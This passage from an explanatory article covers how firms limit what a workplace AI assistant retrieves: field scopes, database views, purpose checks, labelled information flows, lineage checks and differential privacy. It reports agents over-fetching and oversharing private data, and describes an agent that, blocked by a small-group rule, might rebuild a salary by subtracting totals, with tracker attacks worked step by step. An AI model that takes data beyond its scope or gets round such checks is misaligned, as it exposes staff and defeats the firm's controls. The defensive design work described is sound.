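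Suppose Tom asks when Maria from Payments is back from leave. The scope for this task could look like this:

| Part of the scope | The assistant may fetch | It may not fetch |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | The personnel database | Maria's mailbox and calendar, HR's case notes |
| Records | The row for the person Tom named | Everyone else's rows |
| Fields | Name and return date | Leave reason, start date and everything else in the row |
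| Time window | The current absence, plus any that follows it without a gap | Earlier absences and later holidays |

The last row shows why someone has to think the test through. If Maria has booked a holiday that starts the day her sick leave ends, the assistant would give Tom the wrong date unless it retrieved that booking. The start date of her sick leave doesn't help answer Tom's question, and it would show him that Maria has been away for months, which suggests a serious illness.

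Zhang and colleagues recommend that the workflow's owner set the scope with a data steward, a privacy reviewer or someone who knows the field, and that the agent have no part in the decision. That seems right, because an agent that misjudges what it needs when it fetches data would probably make the same mistake when writing its own limits. Setting scopes this way takes staff time, but a firm can keep the work manageable by writing scopes for its most common requests first and sending the rest to a person.

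The scope covers only what the assistant may read. Whether Tom may know the return date is a separate decision.

### Fields and views instead of whole records

Many tools give an agent no way to ask for less data. In *AgentRaft*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when such tools pass data to tools that send it out. They collected 6,675 tools from a public directory and used them as the basis for four test agents, which handled office work, software development, social messaging and data analysis. The agents ran on GPT-5.1 and had 121 functions between them, so the study tested far fewer tools than it collected.

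The researchers found 608 routes by which data could travel from a function that reads private data to one that sends data to a third party, and wrote roughly five requests for each. Every request named the fields to send. In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to email an auditor the date and amount of a payment, and the agent also sends the card number and security code. The researchers counted a field as over-exposed if the agent sent it when the user had not asked for it and the receiving function did not need it.

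Over-exposure occurred in 38% of the 3,035 requests and on 57% of the routes. In the requests that went wrong, 65% of the fields sent were excess. (The paper's abstract and introduction don't make this clear, and the introduction applies the 65% to all the fields that the agents sent.)

The failures were concentrated on some routes. If each request had an independent 38% chance of failing, about 91% of the routes would have failed at least once in five attempts (1 − 0.62⁵). Only 57% did, and on those routes about two-thirds of requests failed. This suggests that particular combinations of tools and data cause most of the failures, so a firm could find them by testing and fix them.

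Three language models voted on which fields were necessary. The researchers checked 400 of the failing requests by hand and found that about 97% of the fields the models had flagged were excess. Because they sampled only requests that had already failed, the check doesn't show how often the models missed a failure completely.

Lin and colleagues recommend breaking broad tools into single-purpose functions, though they did not test this. A smaller change is to let the agent name the fields it wants. The assistant would then request two of Maria's fields instead of calling a function that returns all ten. This takes almost no extra work when the data is already in a database, but the agent still chooses how much to retrieve. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, the agent could list fields or type an asterisk to get all of them. Claude Sonnet 4 used the asterisk on a patient's record when it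 needed only two lab results. The firm should have the database reject any request that uses the asterisk or names a field outside the task's scope.

A view does this more reliably. It is a stored query that behaves like a table but contains only the chosen columns and rows:

```sql
CREATE VIEW return_dates AS
SELECT name, team, leave_end
FROM personnel
WHERE CURRENT_DATE BETWEEN leave_start AND leave_end;
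```

The firm gives the assistant's account access to this view and removes its access to the underlying table. The database then rejects any query for the leave reason, however the model phrases it. The view includes Maria's team so that the assistant can find the right Maria. The assistant could still use the view to list everyone on leave, so a function that takes one name and team and returns one date would be more restrictive. This simple view also misses a holiday that directly follows sick leave, which the function would have to check for.

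The restriction has to cover the fields a query searches on as well as the fields it returns. If the assistant may display only names but may search on any field, it could request the names of everyone whose leave reason is chemotherapy. The result would disclose Maria's diagnosis without displaying the leave reason.

Views and narrow functions take work to maintain. Each new kind of question may need a new one, and staff will complain when the assistant can't answer something simple. Administrators then tend to widen an existing view to save time, and after a few years the view may resemble the original table. Narrow views also can't stop someone from combining several permitted fields to work out a protected one.

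There is some evidence that such limits work better in code than in the prompt. In *From Prompts to Contracts*, Ahn and Kim (2026) built an investment-briefing agent whose code decides which sources and statements may enter an answer. With prompt instructions alone, forbidden investment recommendations and internal log details reached the reader. The checks in code blocked all of these, and all 120 test answers remained useful. A separate guardrail added on top also blocked them, but it refused so often that only 88 answers were useful. The agent used public data about listed companies, so the result may not fully apply to personnel records.

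### Access tied to a purpose

A view can't account for why someone wants the data. The HR officer needs Maria's leave reason to arrange sick pay but not to plan a team lunch, and ordinary permissions treat both requests the same.

Database researchers have worked on this problem for some time. Lahjouji and Colaco trace this work to Hippocratic databases, a proposal to store the purpose and the data subject's consent alongside the data and check both at each access. In purpose-based access control, the database compares the purpose of a query with the purpose for which the organisation collected the data. If HR collected leave reasons only to administer sick pay, a query made for scheduling returns nothing from that column.

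The database still needs a stated purpose for each request. If the assistant states it, it can get the purpose wrong. The firm could instead have each application set the purpose, so that every request from the calendar counts as scheduling and every request from the payroll screen counts as payroll. That works for specialised applications but not for a general chat window, where the same officer may ask about sick pay and a team lunch within a minute.

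Ma, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *MetaPermit*, propose a compromise for open-ended requests. Before each tool call, a language model answers five questions with values from fixed lists:

- Does the user want an action or only a conversation?
- Is the goal clear?
- Could the call do irreversible harm or disclose private data?
- Does the tool serve the user's goal?
- Does the request justify the details of the call?

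The software then decides by applying the first fixed rule that matches the answers, and it blocks the call if no rule matches. If the assistant requested Maria's leave reason to answer Tom, the model should answer no to the last question. The software would then block the call and tell the assistant why, so that it could try again and request only the return date.

The decisions were 31% more consistent than those of a model that allowed or blocked calls directly, and an administrator can check which answer and which rule led to each one. But Ma and colleagues tested the system against prompt injection, where the suspicious detail might be a payment to a stranger. An unnecessary field is harder to notice, and a model that tends to fetch too much may also tend to label the extra data as justified by the request. Consistent decisions can still be wrong, so a firm would need to test this method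 on oversharing before relying on it.

### Searching documents

Mail, meeting notes and HR letters rarely have fields. Lahjouji and Colaco point out that files usually have no access rules for their contents, so an agent that can open a file can read all of it. File names are not a safe guide either. In one case from Zhang and colleagues, an agent checking a patient's glucose also opened an unrelated staff roster, which revealed that a doctor was on medical leave for a slipped disc.

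Agents often find text by similarity search, which turns the query and each passage into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then returns the passages whose numbers are closest to the query's. This finds text on the same subject, whether or not the task needs it. A search for Maria's return from leave is likely to rank an HR note about her chemotherapy near the top, because the note is about the same absence.

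The firm can remove forbidden passages before or after the search ranks them. Filtering afterwards is simple to add to an existing system, but it can leave the assistant with too few passages. If the search returns the ten closest passages and eight are forbidden, the assistant gets only two, and the return date may be in the passage ranked eleventh. Fetching fifty passages and then filtering makes this less likely but takes longer. If the software filters first, it ranks only the permitted passages, so the assistant gets ten if that many exist. The index has to support this, and some fast search methods become slower or miss good matches when the filter excludes most of the collection.

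Either filter must run before the results enter the model's context. It should also withhold the scores of the removed passages, because a high score can reveal that a document about Maria's illness exists. Both filters depend on accurate labels. If HR restricts a folder but the search index keeps the old permissions, the assistant will still find the files.

In an interview for LeadDev's *Frontier AI models haemorrhage sensitive data* (2026), Wenjie Fu, the lead author of *CI-Work*, recommended filtering by role before any data reaches the model's prompt. Most systems check the permissions of the person asking, which did not help when the HR officer asked the assistant to email the Payments team about absences. For a message, the filter should admit only passages that both the sender and every recipient may read. This requires a list of recipients before the search, so the assistant may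 need to settle that list first.

Some documents contain both what the task needs and what the recipient must not see. LeadDev describes an agent negotiating a software renewal that appropriately shared usage figures and competitors' prices with the supplier, but also revealed the company's negotiating tactics, its contingency budget and a planned acquisition. Dividing the source documents into smaller, labelled passages could have allowed a filter to keep the usage figures and drop the tactics.

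Dividing a document works when the sensitive text has its own paragraph, but not when one sentence contains both the fact staff need and the sensitive detail, as in "Maria returns on 20 March, a week after her last round of chemotherapy." Short passages also lose their context, so "back on the 20th" is useless if Maria's name was in the previous passage. Someone also has to label thousands of passages, or a model does it and makes mistakes. For facts that staff often ask about, such as return dates, the firm would do better to copy them into a database field and keep the HR letters out of the assistant's search.

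### A separate component that selects the data

When the firm can't sort its documents in advance, a second model can sort them for each task. This approach began with AirGapAgent, a 2024 design. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes AirGapAgent's central part as a data minimiser, which gives the agent only the user data the task requires.

For Tom's question, a selector would read the HR note and the task's written scope, then pass on one line with Maria's name and return date. The assistant would write its reply from that line alone. The system as a whole still acquires the diagnosis, because the selector reads it, but the data stays in a component that can't send messages, has no contact with Tom, and can discard everything after each task. If Tom then asks about Maria's health, the assistant can't reveal the diagnosis because it never received it.

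The selector adds a model call to every task. It may also pass on the diagnosis because it seems relevant to the leave, or drop something essential, which the assistant can't detect because it never receives the original. Giving the selector the written scope instead of the user's full message should help, because a request to leave nothing out could mislead the selector just as it misleads an ordinary agent.

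A similar component can sit between the agent and its tools and rewrite each call to remove personal data that the tool does not need. *ToolMinimize* (2026) describes such a system. In 90 scenarios run on three models, it reduced the paper's measure of privacy cost by 81% to 92%, and the agents still completed every task. This version decides field by field what is necessary, so it leaves the body of an email unchanged even when the agent has included an irrelevant remark about somebody's recent job loss. An extended version also edits the text inside necessary fields and reduced the same measure by 92% on average, but it redacts text as well as selecting data.

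### Labels that follow the data

The methods so far control what enters the context, but sometimes an agent legitimately needs sensitive data for one step and must keep it out of the next. Suppose the HR officer asks the assistant to process Maria's sick pay and then tell Tom when she will be back. The assistant needs the reason for her leave to process the pay, and that reason is still in the context when the assistant writes to Tom.

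In information-flow control, the software labels each piece of data and carries the label along as the agent uses the data. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a system from Microsoft called FIDES, whose labels can list the people allowed to read each item. When the agent combines two items, the result gets only the readers that both lists share. In the sick pay example:

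1. The return date has the label "all staff", and the leave reason has the label "Maria and HR".
2. Once the model has read both, anything it writes might draw on both. The software therefore labels its output "Maria and HR".
3. The assistant tries to send Tom a message. Tom is not on the list, so the software blocks it.

The check works even if the model misjudges the situation, because the model doesn't make the decision. But it also blocks a harmless message that contains only the date, since the software can't trace which parts of the context influenced the text.

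FIDES reduces this problem by hiding restricted data in variables. The model receives only a placeholder for the leave reason, which it can insert into the sick pay form. The software fills in the actual text when it submits the form. Because the reason never enters the model's context, the model's message to Tom keeps the label "all staff". If the model needs information about the hidden text, it can query an isolated second model that has no tools and must answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no. The firm can then allow these short answers to be shared more widely than the full text.

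Costa and colleagues designed the short answers mainly to guard against prompt injection, and it is hard to fit a malicious instruction into a single yes or no. The limit protects less well against oversharing, because a one-word answer can still disclose sensitive information, such as whether Maria has cancer.

The labels also cost completed tasks. The researchers ran agents based on GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a standard set of 97 simulated tasks, with no attack under way:

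| Task group | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Many of the failures came from checks on whether data was trustworthy. A firm concerned only with oversharing could leave out these checks, which were the only reason the test hid data in variables. FIDES also completed 68% of the travel tasks with OpenAI's o1, compared with 41% with the other model, because o1 handled the variables better. Current models are much stronger than either, so the losses would probably be smaller today.

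*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller drop in task completion with a system that checks only calls that write or share data. The software labels each sensitive record with its owner, based on where the record came from, and a component outside the model inspects every such call. When necessary, a separate model compares the proposed text with the protected records. This second model doesn't see the conversation, so a persuasive request can't influence it. The agent completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, against 75.9% for the best of five alternatives. Between 0% and 3.3% of protected items leaked, but these tests involved people deliberately trying to extract secrets, so the figure doesn't show how well the system prevents unprompted oversharing.

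Labels have two further weaknesses. First, they cover what a message contains but not what an action implies. If the assistant reads everyone's leave reasons and then orders get-well cards only for those who are ill, anybody who sees the order learns who is ill. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would mean forbidding nearly every visible action after the agent has read something confidential. Second, labels can be lost when the software shortens a long conversation. Shah and Kathrotia (2026) warn in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that later checks fail if a summary drops the labels of its sources. If the summary keeps the strictest label, one sensitive item can restrict the whole text. They suggest summarising differently labelled material separately, or leaving restricted results in variables.

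### Results calculated from restricted columns

Shared memory gives agents another way around access controls. Suppose the HR assistant calculates how many working days Payments will lose to medical leave this spring and saves the result. The Payments lead's assistant later finds the number in shared memory. It contains no name or diagnosis, so a filter that looks for sensitive text lets it through. But the HR assistant calculated it from the leave-reason column, which the lead's assistant can't open, and because Maria is the only person on leave, the number reveals how many days of medical leave she is taking.

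*Lineage-Aware Memory Governance* (Sangaraju and Vissa, 2026) deals with this by recording the lineage of each saved result, meaning every table and column that went into it. Let *C* be the columns behind a result, *S* the firm's list of sensitive columns, and *P* the columns that the requester may read. The memory returns the result only if *C* ∩ *S* ⊆ *P*, meaning that the requester may read every sensitive column behind it. Otherwise, the requester's agent has to calculate an answer from data it can access.

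In simulations with two different databases, a shared memory without this check returned results based on forbidden columns in 18.8% and 25.5% of cases. These rates depend on the simulated mix of queries, and the researchers counted every such result as a leak, even company-wide averages that reveal almost nothing about any one person. With complete lineage records, the check blocks all of these results by design. However, it meant agents could reuse a saved result for about 82% of requests instead of 96%, so they had to run roughly 14 more queries per 100 requests.

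The method quickly becomes less effective when records are incomplete. When the simulated memory recorded only half of the columns, the leak rate in the first database was 16.3%, barely better than with no check. The leak rate reached zero once the records were 75% complete in one database and 90% complete in the other.

Software can extract the columns from each query automatically, but it may pick up only the name of a view and miss the restricted columns behind it. Stored procedures, which are small programs inside the database, hide columns in the same way. Sangaraju and Vissa's system treats a result as fully sensitive when extraction fails, so they say such gaps would make it block too much. This doesn't follow for views, because an extractor that reads a view's name without error has not failed. Nothing would trigger the block, and they note that the hidden column would go unrecorded.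 A firm should therefore give the extractor the definition of every view, or treat unknown views as sensitive.

The check also misses restricted data that someone has used to compute a new column, such as a "wellbeing score" based on sick leave, unless the firm records the column's source.

### When the agent has to look first

The main objection to limiting retrieval is that an agent often can't know what it needs until it has seen the data. An agent that may not look at anything irrelevant while searching will sometimes fail. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* lists this among the open problems of data minimisation, noting that it is hard to give an agent minimal privileges when nobody knows the exact data requirements at the start, and that asking the user each time would be a burden.

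Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if one fixed sequence of steps solves it whatever the data contains. Tom's question about Maria is data-independent because the agent only has to look up the return date and put it in the reply. "Do whatever is due on my to-do list" is data-dependent because the list determines the steps. Of the AgentDojo tasks they sorted, only 5% of the office tasks and 10% of the travel tasks were data-dependent, compared with about 43% of the Slack tasks and 44% of the banking tasks. For most of these tasks, someone could have planned the steps before the agent saw any data. Real work is probably messier than a test set, but many requests to an office assistant are repetitive.

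For the rest, the agent can look in stages. The tools that Zhang and colleagues built offer one version of this, in which a first request returns the names of the available fields without any values. The staff assistant could handle Tom's question like this:

1. It asks what the personnel database contains and gets a list of ten field names.
2. It requests the name and return date for Maria in Payments.
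3. If the team has two Marias, the database returns only the number of matches. The assistant asks Tom for a surname.
4. If the assistant still needs another field, it requests that field and gives a reason. The software allows the request if the field is in the task's scope, and otherwise sends it to a person.

The assistant learns that there is a category for leave reasons, but not what Maria's reason is. The extra requests add a little time. The fourth step corresponds to the individual review that HIPAA requires for non-routine requests, and it should be rare if the written scope is good. If staff have to approve a request every few minutes, they will start approving everything.

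Claude Sonnet 4 had the field names available when it requested the whole patient record, so staged requests need a limit that the software enforces. Field names can also be sensitive. Lahjouji and Colaco note that table and column names reveal what an organisation records about people. If a table called "chemotherapy schedule" lists one member of Payments, the table's name is enough to reveal that person's treatment. The firm can hide such tables from the list or give them neutral names. For documents, the first stage could return titles and dates instead of field names, though a title like "Maria: oncology letter" has the same problem.

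Staged requests help least with open questions about causes. If Tom asks why the payments migration is late, Maria's illness may be part of the true answer, and a list of fields written in advance can't determine how much of it the assistant should tell him. The assistant can use the project plan and the leave dates to tell him that the team is one person short until 20 March, which is probably all he needs to reschedule his own work. If he needs more, he should ask the Payments lead, who can check with Maria first.

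## Answering questions about groups without exposing one person

Many questions at work concern a group, so the assistant can answer them without retrieving anybody's row. Suppose Tom wants to borrow the Payments team for his project and asks what the team costs. The firm lets project managers see team totals but keeps individual salaries private. The assistant turns his question into a query:

```sql
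SELECT SUM(salary) FROM personnel WHERE team = 'Payments';
```

The database adds up six salaries and returns one number, 480,000. The assistant can't repeat an individual salary, because none has entered its context. But totals can still reveal a salary, especially when combined.

### Limits on which groups a query may cover

Database researchers call the records that a query covers its query set. The simplest control is to refuse queries whose query set is too small. A total for one person is that person's salary, and in a group of two, each member can subtract their own salary to find the other's. Suppose the firm therefore sets the minimum at five. (k-anonymity applies a similar minimum to released records.)

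Queries need a maximum group size too. The firm's 200 staff earn 15,000,000 in total. If the database also gave the total for everyone except the Payments lead, 14,915,000, anyone could work out that the lead earns 85,000. The database therefore answers only queries that cover between 5 and 195 people.

A minimum group size doesn't help when one person accounts for most of a total. If five people share 300,000 in bonuses and one of them received 280,000, the total is a good estimate of that person's bonus. Denning and Schlorer describe a rule that the US Census Bureau used for economic data, under which a figure is sensitive if a few respondents account for more than a set percentage of it.

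The firm can also limit how many attributes a query may combine, since each one divides the staff into smaller groups. "Payments" describes six people, but "Payments" and "team lead" together describe one. The number of attributes is only a rough guide to group size, though. Site and working hours might divide the staff into four groups of about 50, whereas 20 teams and 30 job titles make 600 combinations for 200 people.

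A better test is the average number of people per combination. In data from 27 databases, Denning and Schlorer found that when this average was 17, about 1% of the combinations contained a single person. A firm of 200 people that required an average of at least 17 could divide its staff into at most 11 groups, so it would have to refuse a breakdown into 20 teams. The test can also miss a group of one when the other groups are large.

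Overlap control refuses a query that shares too many people with an earlier one. This requires a record of past queries, and it blocks most ordinary statistics. Once the database has given the total payroll, for example, it can't give the total for women, because both totals include every woman. Denning and Schlorer concluded that overlap control was of no practical interest.

### How two permitted totals reveal a salary

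Size limits fail against simple subtraction:

| Query | People | Total salary |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | 6 | 480,000 |
| Payments without its lead | 5 | 395,000 |
| Difference | 1 | 85,000 |

Both queries are within the limits, but together they reveal the lead's salary. Averages are no safer, because if all six people average 80,000 and the five without the lead average 79,000, the lead earns 85,000.

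This is an example of Schlorer's individual tracker, which Denning, Denning and Schwartz explain in *The Tracker* (1979). The questioner starts with a description *C* that fits only one person and splits it into two parts, *A* and *B*. Here *A* is "in Payments" and *B* is "team lead". The tracker *T* is everyone who fits *A* but not *B*. If *q* stands for a count or a sum, then

*q*(*C*) = *q*(*A*) − *q*(*T*).

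Schlorer described the method for counts, and Palme showed that it works for sums. Counts can reveal as much as sums. Suppose Maria is the only tester in Payments. A query for the number of people in Payments who are not testers returns five. A query for the number who either are not testers or are on medical leave returns six, so the sixth person must be Maria, and she must be on medical leave.

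Raising the minimum to six would block the five-person query, but the questioner can pad both groups with the same extra people. Payments and the 35-person Support team together earn 2,405,000. Without the Payments lead they earn 2,320,000, and the difference is again the lead's salary of 85,000.

An individual tracker works for one person only. Denning and colleagues also found a general tracker, which works for everyone in the database. If *n* is the number of records and *k* is the minimum query-set size, any group *T* of between 2*k* and *n* − 2*k* people will do. In this firm, that means any group of 10 to 190. The questioner first finds the total for the whole database, *Q*, and then the total for any group *C* that is too small to query:

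*Q* = *q*(*T*) + *q*(not *T*)

*q*(*C*) = *q*(*C* or *T*) + *q*(*C* or not *T*) − *Q*

Suppose 120 people work at head office and together earn 9,000,000, while 80 people, including the Payments lead, work at a branch and together earn 6,000,000. Let *T* be head office.

1. The total for both sites, *Q*, is 15,000,000.
2. Head office plus the Payments lead comes to 121 people and 9,085,000.
3. The branch plus the Payments lead is still 80 people and 6,000,000, because the lead already works there.
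4. Adding the results of steps 2 and 3 gives 15,085,000, and subtracting *Q* leaves 85,000.

The method works because the groups in steps 2 and 3 cover everyone in the firm once, except the lead, whom they cover twice.

General trackers are easy to find. With a minimum group size of five, one always exists if the staff fall into at least 11 distinguishable classes, so 11 different job titles are enough. Even a much higher minimum doesn't solve the problem, because general trackers can exist until the minimum exceeds a quarter of the database, which is 50 people here. Up to a third, a pair of groups can serve the same purpose, and a minimum that high would block most useful questions. Denning and colleagues concluded that a database can't give exact statistics for arbitrary groups and also keep every record completely secret.

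### How an agent builds a tracker by accident

Someone who used a tracker in 1979 had to know the trick. An agent can produce one without any such intention, because it often answers a complicated question by splitting it into simple queries. Suppose Tom asks what share of the Payments salary bill his project would cover if it borrowed everyone except the lead. The assistant might do the following:

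1. It requests the total for Payments and gets 480,000.
2. It requests the total for Payments without the lead and gets 395,000.
3. It divides the second figure by the first and gets 82%.
4. It tells Tom that his project would cover 82% of the bill, or 395,000 out of 480,000.

Tom asked only for a percentage, but the assistant disclosed the lead's salary by showing its working. Leaving out the working would help unless Tom already knew the team's total, because he could then estimate the lead's salary as 18% of 480,000, or about 86,000.

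An agent might also produce such a pair when it checks a total by adding up its parts, or when the database rejects a query. If the assistant requests the lead's salary and gets an error because the group is too small, it may try to get the same number another way. A model that can write database queries can do this subtraction. It is unclear how often agents do this in practice, but none of the steps is unusual.

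The firm can reduce the risk by having the database do the whole calculation and return only the percentage, so the intermediate totals never enter the assistant's context. The firm can also stop the assistant from choosing its own groups. If the only salary function takes a team name and returns the total for the whole team, the assistant can't retrieve a total for Payments that excludes its lead.

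### Hiding cells in a fixed table

Staff will want some breakdowns, and the firm can prepare these in advance as tables. Census offices protect such tables with cell suppression, which means leaving out the sensitive figures and enough others to prevent anyone from calculating them. The following table shows salary totals in thousands, with the number of people in brackets:

| Team | Head office | Branch | Total |
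|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | 395 (5) | 85 (1) | 480 (6) |
| Support | 1,100 (20) | 825 (15) | 1,925 (35) |
| Sales | 1,260 (18) | 840 (12) | 2,100 (30) |
| Total | 2,755 (43) | 1,750 (28) | 4,505 (71) |

The firm has to hide the 85, because it is one person's salary. This is not enough, since a reader can subtract 395 from 480. The firm therefore hides the 395 as well. But a reader can still find the 85 from the branch column, as 1,750 − 825 − 840, so the firm also hides Support's 825. Now Support's row gives the 825 away, as 1,925 − 1,100, and the firm has to hide the 1,100 too:

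| Team | Head office | Branch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | hidden | hidden | 480 |
| Support | hidden | hidden | 1,925 |
| Sales | 1,260 | 840 | 2,100 |
| Total | 2,755 | 1,750 | 4,505 |

From this table alone, a reader can tell only that the branch figure for Payments is between 0 and 480. To protect one salary, the firm has had to hide three harmless figures as well. The firm could have hidden the Sales figures instead of the Support ones, and would normally choose whichever pair its staff need less.

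Working out which cells to hide takes much more computation as tables gain attributes. The pattern of hidden cells also has to cover every table the assistant can read, since a separate table by site and job title might reveal a hidden figure. Denning and Schlorer point out that changes in a live database can quickly make a suppression pattern obsolete. For instance, if a second Payments employee moves to the branch, the firm needs to check the pattern again. The assistant should read only the finished tables, because it could recalculate the hidden cells if it had access to the underlying salaries.

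Merging categories is simpler. If the firm reports Payments and Support together as "Operations", the smallest cell covers 12 people and it doesn't need to hide any cells. But the firm has to fix the groupings in advance, because a user who could get the totals for both Operations and Support could subtract one from the other to find the total for Payments.

### Rounding and sampling

The database can give inexact answers instead of refusing queries. If it rounds every total to the nearest 10,000, it reports 480,000 for Payments and 400,000 for Payments without the lead. Each answer could be off by 5,000, so the lead earns somewhere between 70,000 and 90,000. Rounding to the nearest 50,000 widens the range to 50,000–150,000, but it also changes the reported Payments total to 500,000. Hiding one salary takes a large rounding unit, which makes totals for small teams much less useful.

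With random rounding, the database rounds up or down by chance. To avoid a systematic error, it would round 480,000 up to 500,000 with probability 0.6 and down to 450,000 with probability 0.4. It has to make the same choice whenever it receives the same query. Otherwise, the assistant could repeat the query, perhaps only to retry after an error, and average the answers to estimate the true value. Rounded parts may also not add up to the rounded total, and the assistant could mistake this for an error and run more queries to investigate.

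Denning and Schlorer found that people often take rounded figures literally, and they suggested giving a range instead. Ranges seem useful for agents too, because a model that receives "500,000" will probably repeat it as an exact figure, whereas "450,000 to 550,000" makes the uncertainty clear.

A different approach is to leave some records out of each calculation. Denning, in *Secure Statistical Databases with Random Sample Queries* (1980), proposed including each matching record with a fixed probability *p*. The choice depends on the record and the wording of the query, so an identical query gets an identical answer. For a count of *n* people, the typical relative error is

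√((1 − *p*) / (*np*)).

With *p* = 0.9375, this gives an error of about 2% for all 200 staff and 11% for the six people in Payments. Denning simulated tracker attacks with the same *p* on databases of 100 to 1,000 records. The attacker's estimates of one person's value were off by 442% to 589% on average, because subtracting one large total from another turned small errors into huge ones.

The method protects small groups poorly. The sample includes all six Payments records 68% of the time, and all five records for the team without its lead 72% of the time. If the samples are independent, both are complete about half the time (0.68 × 0.72), and the subtraction then gives exactly 85,000. Denning therefore thought that sampling might also need a minimum query-set size, unless *p* was low for small groups.

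An attacker can also average the answers to differently worded queries about the same people. Denning estimated that it would take about 100 such queries to find an exact count for a group of 100. This would be tedious by hand but easy for software, and an agent that rewrites its own queries may do some of it unintentionally. Making the sample depend on which records match, instead of how the query describes them, prevents this. Even then, a questioner can split the group in several ways, add up the answers for each split, and average the sums.

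### Differential privacy

Rounding and sampling stop some attacks but offer no general guarantee. Differential privacy, which Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith introduced in 2006, limits how much anyone can learn about one person from an answer, whatever method they use. Let *D* and *D*′ be two databases that differ by one person's record. A randomised method *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible outputs,

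Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ.

Epsilon (ε) limits how much one record can change the probability of any output, so a smaller value means more privacy. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for failure, set to zero in the salary examples below. With ε = 1, including the lead's record can make an output at most e (about 2.7) times as likely.

*From One Query to Many* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of privacy guarantees for systems that retrieve documents, calculates how well someone could use the output to guess whether a particular record is in the database. At ε = 1, the rate of correct "yes" guesses can exceed the rate of false ones by at most 46 percentage points. At ε = 10, the limit is 99.99 points, so the guarantee rules out almost nothing. A method may still protect people better than its guarantee requires.

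The standard way to release a total is the Laplace mechanism:

1. Find Δ, the most that one person can change the answer. If the firm counts any salary above 200,000 as 200,000, then Δ = 200,000.
2. Calculate the scale of the noise, *b* = Δ/ε. With ε = 1, *b* = 200,000.
3. Draw a random number from the Laplace distribution, whose density at *x* is e^(−|*x*|/*b*)/(2*b*), and add it to the true total.

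This satisfies the definition because adding or removing one person moves the true total by at most Δ, which changes the probability density of any result by a factor of at most e^(Δ/*b*) = e^ε.

The average size of the error is *b*, here 200,000. This is about 1.3% of the 15,000,000 payroll but 42% of the Payments total. The noise is the same in both cases because it has to hide one person's salary, however many other people are in the group. The subtraction attack now fails because the difference between two noisy totals has an average error of 300,000, far more than the lead's salary.

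A lower cap would reduce the noise but understate the totals if anyone earned more than the cap. The firm should choose the cap without looking at the salaries, because setting it at the highest salary would reveal that salary.

Each further answer weakens the guarantee. Under basic composition, the epsilons of separate answers add up, so if twenty queries share a total of ε = 1, each gets 0.05. The typical error in each answer then rises twentyfold to 4,000,000, which is 27% of the payroll and more than eight times the Payments total. More careful accounting can help, but often not by much. In Zhang's example of 100 answers at ε = 1 each, the best possible general bound on the total ε is about 83.5 instead of 100, with a very small δ.

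This is a problem for agents, which may run several queries to answer one question. The firm can avoid adding to the privacy loss with every query by releasing a table of noisy totals for all teams at once. Because each employee belongs to only one team, the whole table uses the same ε = 1 as a single total. The assistant can then read the table as often as needed, because calculations on released figures don't weaken the guarantee unless they use the original data again. The table would still be too inaccurate for budgeting a six-person team.

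### Why accurate answers have to run out

In 2003 Dinur and Nissim proved that no method can give accurate answers to any number of questions without exposing individuals. They described a database as a list of *n* secrets, each either 0 or 1, such as whether each of the firm's 200 staff has taken medical leave this year. A questioner can name any group and receive the number of 1s in it, with an error of at most *E*.

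Suppose a database stores a secret 0 or 1 for each of 200 people. For every possible group, it tells a questioner how many members have a 1, with an error of at most *E*. The questioner then searches for a list of 200 guesses that fits all the answers to within *E*. Any such list is wrong about at most 4*E* people. The people whom the list wrongly marks as 1 form one of the groups. The true count for this group is zero, and the list's count is the size of the group. Both counts are within *E* of the database's answer, so the group contains at most 2*E* people. The same limit applies to the people whom the list wrongly marks as 0. If every answer is accurate to within five people, the questioner therefore gets at least 180 of the 200 secrets right.

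Nobody could ask about all 2²⁰⁰ groups, but Dinur and Nissim also showed that far fewer queries are enough to recover most of the secrets if the errors are well below √*n*. The number of queries needed grows only polynomially with *n*. For 200 people, √*n* is about 14, although the result concerns how the risk grows with database size and doesn't set an exact threshold for one firm.

Tom is unlikely to carry out this attack by accident, but it limits what the firm can promise its staff. An assistant that gives accurate answers to unlimited questions about arbitrary groups can't protect staff records, whatever kind of noise it uses.

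### Private answers from documents

Since 2024, researchers have applied differential privacy to systems that answer questions from a private collection of documents. A common approach is to look for agreement between documents, so that no single one has much influence. *Differentially Private Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Tang, Flemings and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that retrieves 80 documents and has the model answer the question from each one separately. The software counts how many answers contain each word, adds noise, and releases the most common words only if they are clearly more frequent than the rest. The model then writes the final answer using only the question and those words.

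They tested this on 100 questions from Natural Questions, a standard dataset whose questions can be answered from Wikipedia, and scored each answer by how well its words matched the correct answer. With Llama 3.2 3B, the score was 21.67 out of 100 without retrieval, 22.55 at ε = 2 and 25.18 at ε = 8. At ε = 1, retrieval helped little or not at all. Each ε applies to a single answer, so under basic composition, 100 answers at ε = 2 have a total ε of 200.

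Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Private-RAG*, limit the total privacy loss by giving each document its own budget. Each question uses only the budgets of documents sufficiently relevant to it, and the system stops using a document once its budget runs out. In most of their tests, the system answered 100 questions better than a model without retrieval at a total ε of 10. An earlier method, applied to each question separately, needed a total ε of more than 1,000 for comparable results.

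The drawback is that popular documents soon become unavailable, probably within a few hours for something like a firm's holiday policy. In the main experiments, each document could contribute to only one question. According to Zhang's survey, a document relevant to 1% of questions would then have a half-life of about 70 questions, and one relevant to a quarter of them would have a half-life of fewer than three.

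Sun, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Only Pay What You Must Spend*, spend less of the budget by using private documents only for words that the model can't confidently predict by itself. They compared their method with the one above on 100 questions from Natural Questions:

| Share of questions answered correctly | OPT-1.3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 31% | 79% |
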